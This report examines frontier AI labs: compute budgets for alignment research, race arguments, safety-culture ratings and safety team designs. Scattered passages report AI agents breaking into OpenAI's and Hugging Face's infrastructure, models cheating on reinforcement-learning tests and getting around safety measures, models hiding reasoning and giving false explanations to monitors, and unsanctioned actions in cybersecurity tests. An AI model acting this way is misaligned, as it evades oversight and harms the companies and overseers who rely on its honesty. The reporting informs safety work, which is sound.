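# Culture, safety teams and compute for alignment research at frontier AI labs

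## What alignment research needs, and how a lab divides its compute

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people at most intellectual work, and they discuss superintelligence, a far more capable system, as the next step. They say that nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control, and that finding out will take researchers and a great deal of computing power. Kahn (2024) recounts in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI publicly promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a lab keeps such a promise, partly because the lab uses the same chips to serve customers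 and train its next model.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of safety research, which also includes testing models for dangerous abilities and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Capabilities research is any work that makes models more able, so a project can be both safety and capabilities research. Safeguards are systems that monitor or block harmful use or behaviour while a model is in operation. They are not research, and they need chips for as long as the model is in use.

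Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Analysts count it in chip-hours, or convert a mixed stock of chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, does this conversion in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by comparing each chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second with the H100's 1,979 trillion. Long rental contracts in August 2025 cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent. At that price, renting a thousand H100s for a month costs about $1 million.

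### Why alignment research uses chips

Much alignment research consists of experiments on large models. To learn whether a new training method makes a model more honest, researchers have to train one version with the method and one without, then ask both many questions. Small models need less compute, but they can't be used to study behaviour that only capable models show. In December 2023, Superalignment, the OpenAI team behind that year's promise, published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, to simulate people supervising a system more capable than they are. One person familiar with the team told Kahn that a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

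In other experiments, researchers deliberately train a fault, such as a hidden goal, into a test model that nobody would want to release, then check whether their detection methods find it. Starting from an existing model takes far less compute than the original training did, but a convincing result may require dozens of test models, with different faults put in by different methods. For interpretability research, researchers run a model over a large body of text, record its internal activity, and often train a second network to turn the record into something a person can read. Running the model and training the second network both take more compute as the model gets larger.

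Research by AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, is the newest demand for compute and may become the largest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research organisation, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 at the median and $1.75 million at the 90th percentile. The organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. These figures cover everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

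OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could work on alignment too. If that happens, alignment research will depend less on the number of trained people and more on the number of chips. People are still a constraint. In the six months before the report, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once.

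### Where the compute goes

Most of the compute a lab uses for research falls outside the common division into training and inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of it paid for the final training runs, which produced released models. The rest went to smaller trial runs, the generation of artificial training data, basic research and other development work.

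The estimate for final runs comes from a simple formula:

cost = operations in the run ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with research spending at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the companies' stock-market filings. Final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the three companies differ a good deal in size and business, and each used most of its research compute for work other than final runs. Safety research draws on that larger part, so it competes first with trial runs and data generation, and a lab could expand it considerably without taking compute from a final run.

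Inference for customers is the other large use of compute. OpenAI's compute in 2025 went about half to research and development and half to inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with more going to research the year before. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI uses press reports to estimate $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference, which would put customers at about 40%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) derives upper limits from Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public in 2026. By that calculation, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The remainder is not only research, since it includes free users and the company's internal use of its models. Safety research is a small share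 of any of these totals. Anthropic measured it at about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026.

Compute used for safeguards is harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used in training, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Some experiments with Astra, its most advanced class of model, continued between 20 July and 6 August. Measured by chip allocation, most of them tested safety and security improvements. OpenAI could count that compute as safety research, as safeguards or as ordinary development of Astra, and the share of its compute classed as safety would depend on the choice.

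Research workloads waste more chip time than final runs do, because experiments fail, engineers stop to debug, and machines wait between jobs. Denain and Wu therefore warn that a workload's share of spending differs from its share of the computation performed. A final run that accounts for 10% of spending probably performs more than 10% of the computation.

### How much compute the labs have

Epoch AI published its latest compute estimates for five developers in September 2026. They combine research, training and inference at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers each interval 90% likely to contain the true number.

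| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Which chips fill the power capacity it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | DeepMind's part of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Power figure comes from a rival |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | The lab's part of Meta's chips |
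| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Smaller sites beyond its two main data centres |

OpenAI's estimate is the best supported. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales mix to estimate how many chips that capacity could run. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill, gives 1.64 million, close to the first.

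Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI treats the memo as possibly biased and widens its uncertainty interval accordingly. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's, while its power capacity in the memo was about three quarters of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the gap.

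The estimate of DeepMind's compute depends on guesses about how Google divides its AI compute. About half of it served Google's cloud business in 2025, according to the company's finance chief. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of Google's roughly 3.4 million working H100-equivalents. The true share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. This uncertainty makes it hard to tell what share of its compute DeepMind devotes to safety. If it gave safety research the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, that would be about 5% of its compute at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and about 2% at the top.

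All these numbers also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million.

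### Who decides

The most detailed account of how a lab allocates compute concerns OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. It comes from about half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. The company had a regular compute budget and reassessed allocations every quarter. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers with a new project could request "flex" compute beyond their budgeted amount. OpenAI refused most of the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the decisions, but others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in making them.

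If an experiment turns up something unexpected in its second week, the team needs compute for a follow-up. It must either wait for the next quarterly budget, which may be months away, or get a flex request approved. Approval depends a good deal on who argues the case. Kahn's sources believed that Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who led Superalignment with Jan Leike, was the only team member with enough standing in the company to win approval.

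More recent documents give more detail about the pool of chips than about the people in charge of it. Anthropic's S-1, as quoted by Gan, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that assigns workloads to different makes of chip across several cloud providers. The software lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier, but somebody still has to decide how much compute each purpose gets. According to OpenAI's September 2026 account, people there still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

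DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs must compete for chips within their parent companies, which also need them for advertising, search or cloud customers, before dividing compute among their own teams. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally promised the lab more compute per researcher than any rival. A safety team at either lab can use only the compute that the lab obtains from its parent.

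### What a chip-hour for safety costs

Labs buy most of their compute under multi-year contracts, so their total is nearly fixed over any few months. Each chip-hour that goes to safety research therefore has to come from another use, which in Gan's model is either serving customers or capabilities research.

Chips that serve customers bring in revenue immediately. By Forlini's reading of the S-1, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. That average understates what a chip earns when it serves customers, because most of the chips were doing other work. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending over the half-year. If they accounted for the full 27% in the second quarter, serving them took about $1.5 billion, and each of those dollars brought in more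 than seven dollars of revenue. The next chip might earn less than the average one, but probably not much less while customers are waiting for capacity. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the growth at about tenfold a year for demand and three- to fourfold for supply.

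Taking the chip-hour from capabilities research has no immediate effect, but it later makes a model weaker or delays it. In Gan's baseline scenario, a lab that moves one percentage point of its compute from capabilities to safety research finishes 18 months of development 0.11 months late, or about three days. Moving roughly nine points delays it by 1.17 months. The delays are this small because Gan assumes that halving research compute slows progress by about 30% and that the stock of chips doubles every six months. Even so, a lab with close rivals may consider a month's delay serious, and Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea why. Revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that growth weak by the company's standards. He attributes this largely to a period when its models compared less well with competitors', though he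 also mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

Safety research sometimes takes less away from a lab's other work than the amount of compute it uses would suggest. Some safety work also improves the model, which offsets part of the compute used, and the tests OpenAI ran in July and August helped it resume training under stronger controls. Chips that suit research may also serve customers poorly, so using them for safety research may take less away from products.

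When a safety rule frees chips from one project, other projects soon use them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which absorbed about 85% of the chips that Astra-class models had lost.

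## How the expectation of AGI shapes a lab's culture

The people who decide how a lab uses its chips work among colleagues who expect AGI soon. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the company was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company, and that most of the path ahead was already lit. Someone who believes this has equally good reasons to hurry and to be careful, so colleagues who share the forecast disagree about what to do. Their disagreement has affected whom the labs hire, what they publish, how fast they work and who leaves.

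### Hiring, secrecy and pace

OpenAI's founders recruited largely on moral grounds. Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker profile, report that Altman told early recruits OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took significant pay cuts to join. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16* (2026), quotes the profile at length and considers OpenAI's claim to be the good guys perhaps its most important selling point. The claim helped recruit Ilya Sutskever, who became chief scientist, and made money cheaper to raise. Presumably it also attracted people who already found AGI plausible and frightening.

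Safety work no longer requires a financial sacrifice. Around the start of 2026, OpenAI offered $550,000 a year for a head of preparedness, whose job is to reduce the dangers of AI. Altman warned that the job would be stressful, according to Fortune.

At OpenAI, Sutskever turned the expectation of AGI into something close to a ritual. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that he constantly said "feel the AGI", led staff in chanting it at the 2022 holiday party, and burned a wooden effigy of an unaligned AI at a leadership retreat. By autumn 2023 he was sending secret memos to fellow board members about whether Altman was fit to run the company.

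Staff who join a lab for its mission can threaten to leave over it. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed a plan to make national governments compete to fund the company. Jack Clark, then its policy director, recalled that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wanted a prisoner's dilemma in which it would feel dangerous for a country not to pay. Brockman maintains that he wasn't serious. The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. One former colleague told the New Yorker that the risk of losing staff mattered more to Sam Altman than the risk of a war between great powers.

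Expecting AGI also leads labs to secrecy. Publishing a method that could help somebody build a dangerous system is hard to defend and can't be undone. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. By 2026 labs were withholding whole models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers a model that Anthropic chose to describe publicly but had no plans to release, though its staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data.

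Secrecy can also keep information from the people who are supposed to supervise a lab. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. One board member, McCauley, learned of this when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the board.

Labs feel pressure to move faster because they expect AI to speed up AI research. Altman wrote in 2025 that progress would be very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month. On that view, a lead of a few months is worth more each year, because the leader can use its better models to extend it. The process has already started, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* cites Anthropic's disclosure that by May 2026 its model Claude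 was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. That summer, Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote in support of an employee petition that the pace put pressure on labs to cut corners on safety.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review industrial and military disasters for lessons about AI, and list "permanent rush cultures" among the causes. They count talk of an "AI race" as a form of the same problem. When a project runs late, managers tend to make up the time by cutting safety margins. The USS Scorpion is the only vessel lost in an accident among those covered by SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for assuring the quality of submarine hulls. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner during the Cold War.

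### The race argument

People at the labs reconcile AGI's danger with their hurry to build it by arguing that it is coming anyway, so careful developers should build it first. The argument depends on five premises, and critics object to each.

1. *Somebody will build AGI whatever any one lab does.* Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the benefits are enormous, the cost falls every year and more developers keep joining, so that stopping the technology would require something like a global surveillance regime. Against this, only a handful of companies can afford frontier training. An agreement among them, or firm rules in the countries where they operate, could slow the work a good deal without watching everybody. The labs also make the premise truer by acting on it. Two of its three authors have since moved towards the objection: Constantin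 (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up.

2. *It matters a great deal who builds it first.* Altman held this in 2015, when he wanted regulation to slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys. It assumes that the first builder can control the result. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) attacked the assumption in the week after OpenAI's launch, with a parable about an easily made atomic device that destroys a hemisphere unless its maker gets every detail right. In a passage that the Future of Life Institute also carries, its author complains that people discuss who will "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave. If nobody can control the system, the builder's good character is of little help. OpenAI's founders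 did not hold the premise consistently either. At the launch Altman argued that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor better than a single very powerful one.

3. *This lab is more careful than its rivals.* Every lab can believe this about itself. Altman persuaded Elon Musk to fund OpenAI on the ground that Google should not be the one to develop AI, and former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Reputations also shift. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra over its possible cyberattack abilities. Anthropic said that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treats this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

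4. *A lab has to be at the frontier to make AI safe.* In its charter OpenAI rejects policy and safety advocacy alone as insufficient. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI added that its best safety work had come from work with its most capable models. There is something to this, since some behaviour appears only in capable models. The objection concerns the price. A frontier lab uses most of its research compute to make models stronger, so each safety result comes with a much larger contribution to the race. Outside researchers could study the same models if the existing labs gave them access, without adding another competitor.

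5. *The lab will use its lead to slow down when that becomes necessary.* OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are evidence in favour, as are the delays to the early training of a recent model that Anthropic accepted for the sake of security. The evidence against is that competitors rarely wait. When Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds in early 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), although OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. Written commitments have loosened too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study they revised in 2026, note that in February of that year Anthropic removed its promises to pause unilaterally, with a long public explanation. Google DeepMind now allows itself to justify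 a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors have already caused.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the third and fourth premises. Suppose that without the careful lab a rival builds AGI, with some probability of catastrophe. If the careful lab enters the race, it may get there first and do better, but the extra competition makes everyone hastier. Entering reduces the total risk only if

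chance of winning × (rival's risk − careful lab's risk) > risk added by the extra competition

If the careful lab has a one in four chance of winning, and its AGI would carry a 10% risk compared with 20% for the rival's, its entry lowers the expected risk by 2.5 percentage points. But if its entry also makes everyone's AGI more than 2.5 points riskier, it should have stayed out. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. People at a lab are also badly placed to estimate them, since they have strong reasons to think well of their own care and little reason to consider how rivals respond to them.

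### The promise to help a rival, and the founding of Anthropic

OpenAI's charter contains an unusual answer to the fifth premise. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race in the last stages of AGI development that left too little time to make the technology safe. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

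If such a promise is credible, it relieves the pressure to rush at the end, because a leader who knows that the runner-up will help rather than overtake can stop and test. But the wording leaves large gaps. OpenAI alone would judge whether the rival was close to AGI and whether its values were good enough, and the clause doesn't apply when OpenAI itself is in front. In 2023 the company still cited the clause as one of the ways its structure kept it from racing.

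The clause had already helped to break up the company's leadership. During negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment, Dario Amodei, a senior researcher, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that allowed Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger, and so from fully joining forces with a rival. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the New Yorker, Amodei recalls that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm its existence to him, though Altman doesn't remember this.

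Amodei's notes describe a meeting at which Altman accused him and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, of plotting a coup. Altman recalls accusing them only of political behaviour. In 2020 the Amodeis and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic. The story mixes a dispute over safety with a loss of trust in Altman. Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Much of the story comes from the notes of Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's chief rival.

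The people who had cared most about the promise not to race thus started a second company in the race. By the argument's logic, this was reasonable if they really were more careful. But their departure also took some of the strongest advocates of caution out of OpenAI and gave it a new competitor.

Farrow and Marantz observed that the moment for OpenAI to stop competing had arguably come when Altman announced in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". OpenAI kept competing, and the current commitments that Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* in April 2026 do not include the promise to stop and assist. Instead, he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman also promised to be open about when and why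 the company's principles change, but he did not mention the clause or explain its absence.

### How Altman's tone changed

Altman's public writing changed in the same way over ten years. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it might wipe people out through indifference while pursuing some other goal. He also thought progress could look slow and then get out of control very quickly. In the second part, he asked governments to regulate it and thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading the drafts.

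In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman describes much the same process with little of the fear. He calls today's use of AI to help build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and says the exponential curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He expects that people will lose whole classes of jobs but adapt, and that new wonders will become routine.

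Farrow and Marantz read the essay as turning a deadly threat into an inconvenience, because Altman's example of misaligned AI is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling. That is a little unfair, since his plan puts solving alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widespread, and his definition of alignment is demanding, requiring a robust guarantee that systems will act on what people collectively want over the long term. But he no longer mentions extinction, or the possibility that alignment might be so hard that humanity does not survive. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman was trying to convince readers that all would be fine when, by default, it would not.

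Critics often cite OpenAI's mission statement as further evidence. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, finds that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The change in wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mission sentence in the 2018 charter was almost identical and did not contain "safely" either.

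Altman's tone has not shifted in only one direction. In April 2026, after somebody threw an incendiary device at his house, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", as PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports. He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. In July he told an interviewer that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). At the end of November, after a summer in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the company's systems, he and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That is closer to his 2015 position than anything in the 2025 essay.

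### What staff reported in 2026

Public warnings by employees became frequent in 2026. In February several experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies raised alarms, and some quit in protest. One Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry (Axios, 2026). After agents from OpenAI attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a source told Axios that the incident had changed how people at the labs thought about building larger systems safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

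In September, Jacob Coxon wrote in posts quoted by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In its coverage of an Anthropic researcher's resignation, Fortune (2026) also quotes another critic, Marks. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, while researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He added that more senior employees are more concerned.

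The broadest report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), appeared on 24 November and drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe those models can be released safely. They also said that the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

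Mills's sources gave two technical reasons. A more capable model finds more ways to cheat on the tests used in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety measures. Researchers also used to rely on models writing out their reasoning, which a monitor could check, but the newest models show less of their reasoning, and some have given false explanations to the people monitoring them.

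Staff draw different conclusions from this. Some believe the problems are fixable, while others want to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones altogether. Internal use would keep a dangerous model from the public, but the lab would still give it access to code, research and training data. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

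All of this comes from two dozen unnamed sources, some of them outside the companies, who cannot show how common a view is among thousands of employees. They do establish that the argument is going on. Their description of the leadership is also hard to reconcile with Marks's. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Marks may have had senior researchers in mind rather than executives. It's also possible that executives are just as worried and their staff see only their decisions. A worried executive who accepts the race argument would make much the same decisions as an indifferent one.

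### The sceptical reading

Sceptics have a simpler explanation. A company that claims to be building the most important technology in history can recruit people for less, raise more money and ask for rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

The evidence on recruitment is good, since OpenAI did hire talented programmers at a discount. Jan Leike of the Superalignment team called even the 2023 compute pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". In 2017, Altman sought government funding by telling US intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI equivalent of the Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said he had heard things, but he never supplied any. He has since said he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. In January 2025 he announced that OpenAI was confident it knew how to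 build AGI, then complained about online hype later that month (The Washington Times, 2025). Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of his forecasts to "hustles" or "pitches".

The claim about regulation is the weakest of the three. Detailed safety rules tend to favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. But the New Yorker's reporters found that while Altman called for regulation in public, OpenAI quietly lobbied against bills that contained much of what he had asked for. A company that wanted rules as a barrier to rivals would have supported those bills. OpenAI's conduct suggests that it wanted credit for asking for rules but preferred not to have them. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for binding regulation, and the suspicion that he wants it as a barrier to rivals is harder to test.

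Defenders of the labs can point out that Altman published his fears months before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI company to promote. They can also cite actions that put money at risk. OpenAI delayed a flagship product in August 2026, and employees told a reporter in November that the models were unsafe, days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when many of them had money to lose. The models' results have since weakened the objection that calling a model "too powerful to release" also advertises it. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no products to sell, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests.

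Mowshowitz suspects that Altman may have followed his incentives throughout, stressing AI's dangers when he needed idealistic staff and playing them down when he needed customers. If so, how alarmed or calm he sounds is poor evidence about the risk.

Kroll and colleagues are sceptical for another reason. They reject the framing of risk "from AI" as a hypothetical future event because they think it draws attention away from the organisations in which accidents develop. The incidents of 2026 weaken the claim that the risk is hypothetical, since systems now in use have attacked real companies. But they support the focus on organisations, because an escaped agent also results from people's decisions about access, monitoring and deadlines.

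### Safety culture and its ratings

Safety engineers use the term safety culture for the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people in an organisation raise, hear and act on safety concerns. The term became common after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency later defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues the attention they deserve as an overriding priority. Because the definition includes an organisation's characteristics as well as people's attitudes, a company that rewards only launches has a poor safety culture even if some of its engineers worry about safety.

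Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers often treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. A company can quickly write a policy or appoint a critic, but whether anything changes depends on pay, promotion, rank and what happened to the last person who objected. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has little effect when everybody knows that the dissent is a formality.

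Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, several engineers warned repeatedly that the cold put the rockets outside the temperatures they were designed for. The engineers were allowed to speak, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Dissenters therefore need protected channels and real power over the outcome. Dissent helps most when an organisation agrees beforehand which concerns will stop a launch, so that nobody has to win that argument again under a deadline.

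Large technology companies already do this for reliability. In site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running, managers set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. Once a service has used up its budget, delaying new features becomes normal. Leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The method works because the companies have committed in advance to putting reliability ahead of the next release. For a frontier lab, the equivalent would be a test result that stops a training run without further debate about competitors.

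Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, have tried to measure how far companies commit to such practices. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies that describe how developers identify and manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion gets a score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with lower scores for phrases such as "may consider". Other team members reviewed every initial score for consistency.

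Anthropic came first overall with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%. Three of the criteria concern culture.

| Criterion | Highest scores | What earned them | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone set by leaders | Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon, 50% | Written statements that the risks are serious | Meta and Google DeepMind, 10% |
| Risk culture in daily work | NVIDIA, 75%; Anthropic and xAI, 50% | Safety drills and interviews with engineers; security training; a possible staff survey | 8 of 12 companies, 10% or lower |
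| Speaking up | Anthropic and G42, 90%; Microsoft and xAI, 75% | Anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation | OpenAI, 25%; most others, 10% or lower |

The companies did better on formal procedures. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for defining how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model. But seven scored 10% or lower for having someone whose job is to challenge management. OpenAI was one of the three highest scorers on this criterion, at 50%, but it allows its leaders to decide without its Safety Advisory Group. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, but the median was 20%, so the usual problem is that companies have not adopted measures already in use elsewhere.

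The scores are based on companies' written frameworks, so a company that ignores a good framework can still outscore one with good habits and a short framework. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety report although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also check whether a process exists but cannot tell whether it works. Anthropic's 50% for risk culture rests on compulsory information security training, which is little evidence of how its managers treat a researcher who wants to delay a launch. The researchers had helped G42 write its framework, and they scored Anthropic on a May 2025 policy that the company has since replaced.

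Outsiders seldom see what happens after someone objects, which would be better evidence. Anthropic's 90% score for speaking up reflects a written promise of anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contracts that stop staff from criticising the company over safety. Eighteen months after Anthropic adopted that policy, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI described their fears to a reporter on condition of anonymity. They may have raised the same fears internally and lost the argument, or they may never have trusted the reporting channel.

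## How labs set up, reorganise and dissolve safety teams

Where a person works in a lab, and whom they report to, partly determines whether their safety concerns reach someone who can act on them. Frontier labs have tried four main ways of organising safety staff, and a large lab may use several at once. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI because its reorganisations are the best documented.

### Four designs

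A separate research team works on problems that today's products don't have yet. The best-known example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which set out in 2023 to learn within four years how to control superintelligence. It produced methods and published experiments. Sutskever's rank put it close to the top of the company, but it had no formal say over releases. A team like this risks being neglected, because no launch depends on its work and no manager with a deadline will argue for it.

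Safety researchers can also work inside the groups that train and release models. They design the rewards and examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, run checks before a launch and write the accompanying safety report. They answer to research or product managers, and can delay a release only by persuading those managers. The problem with this arrangement is the launch schedule. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that the company sprints from launch to launch, leaving too little room for care. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". That approach is poorly suited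 to risks where even one accident would be unacceptable.

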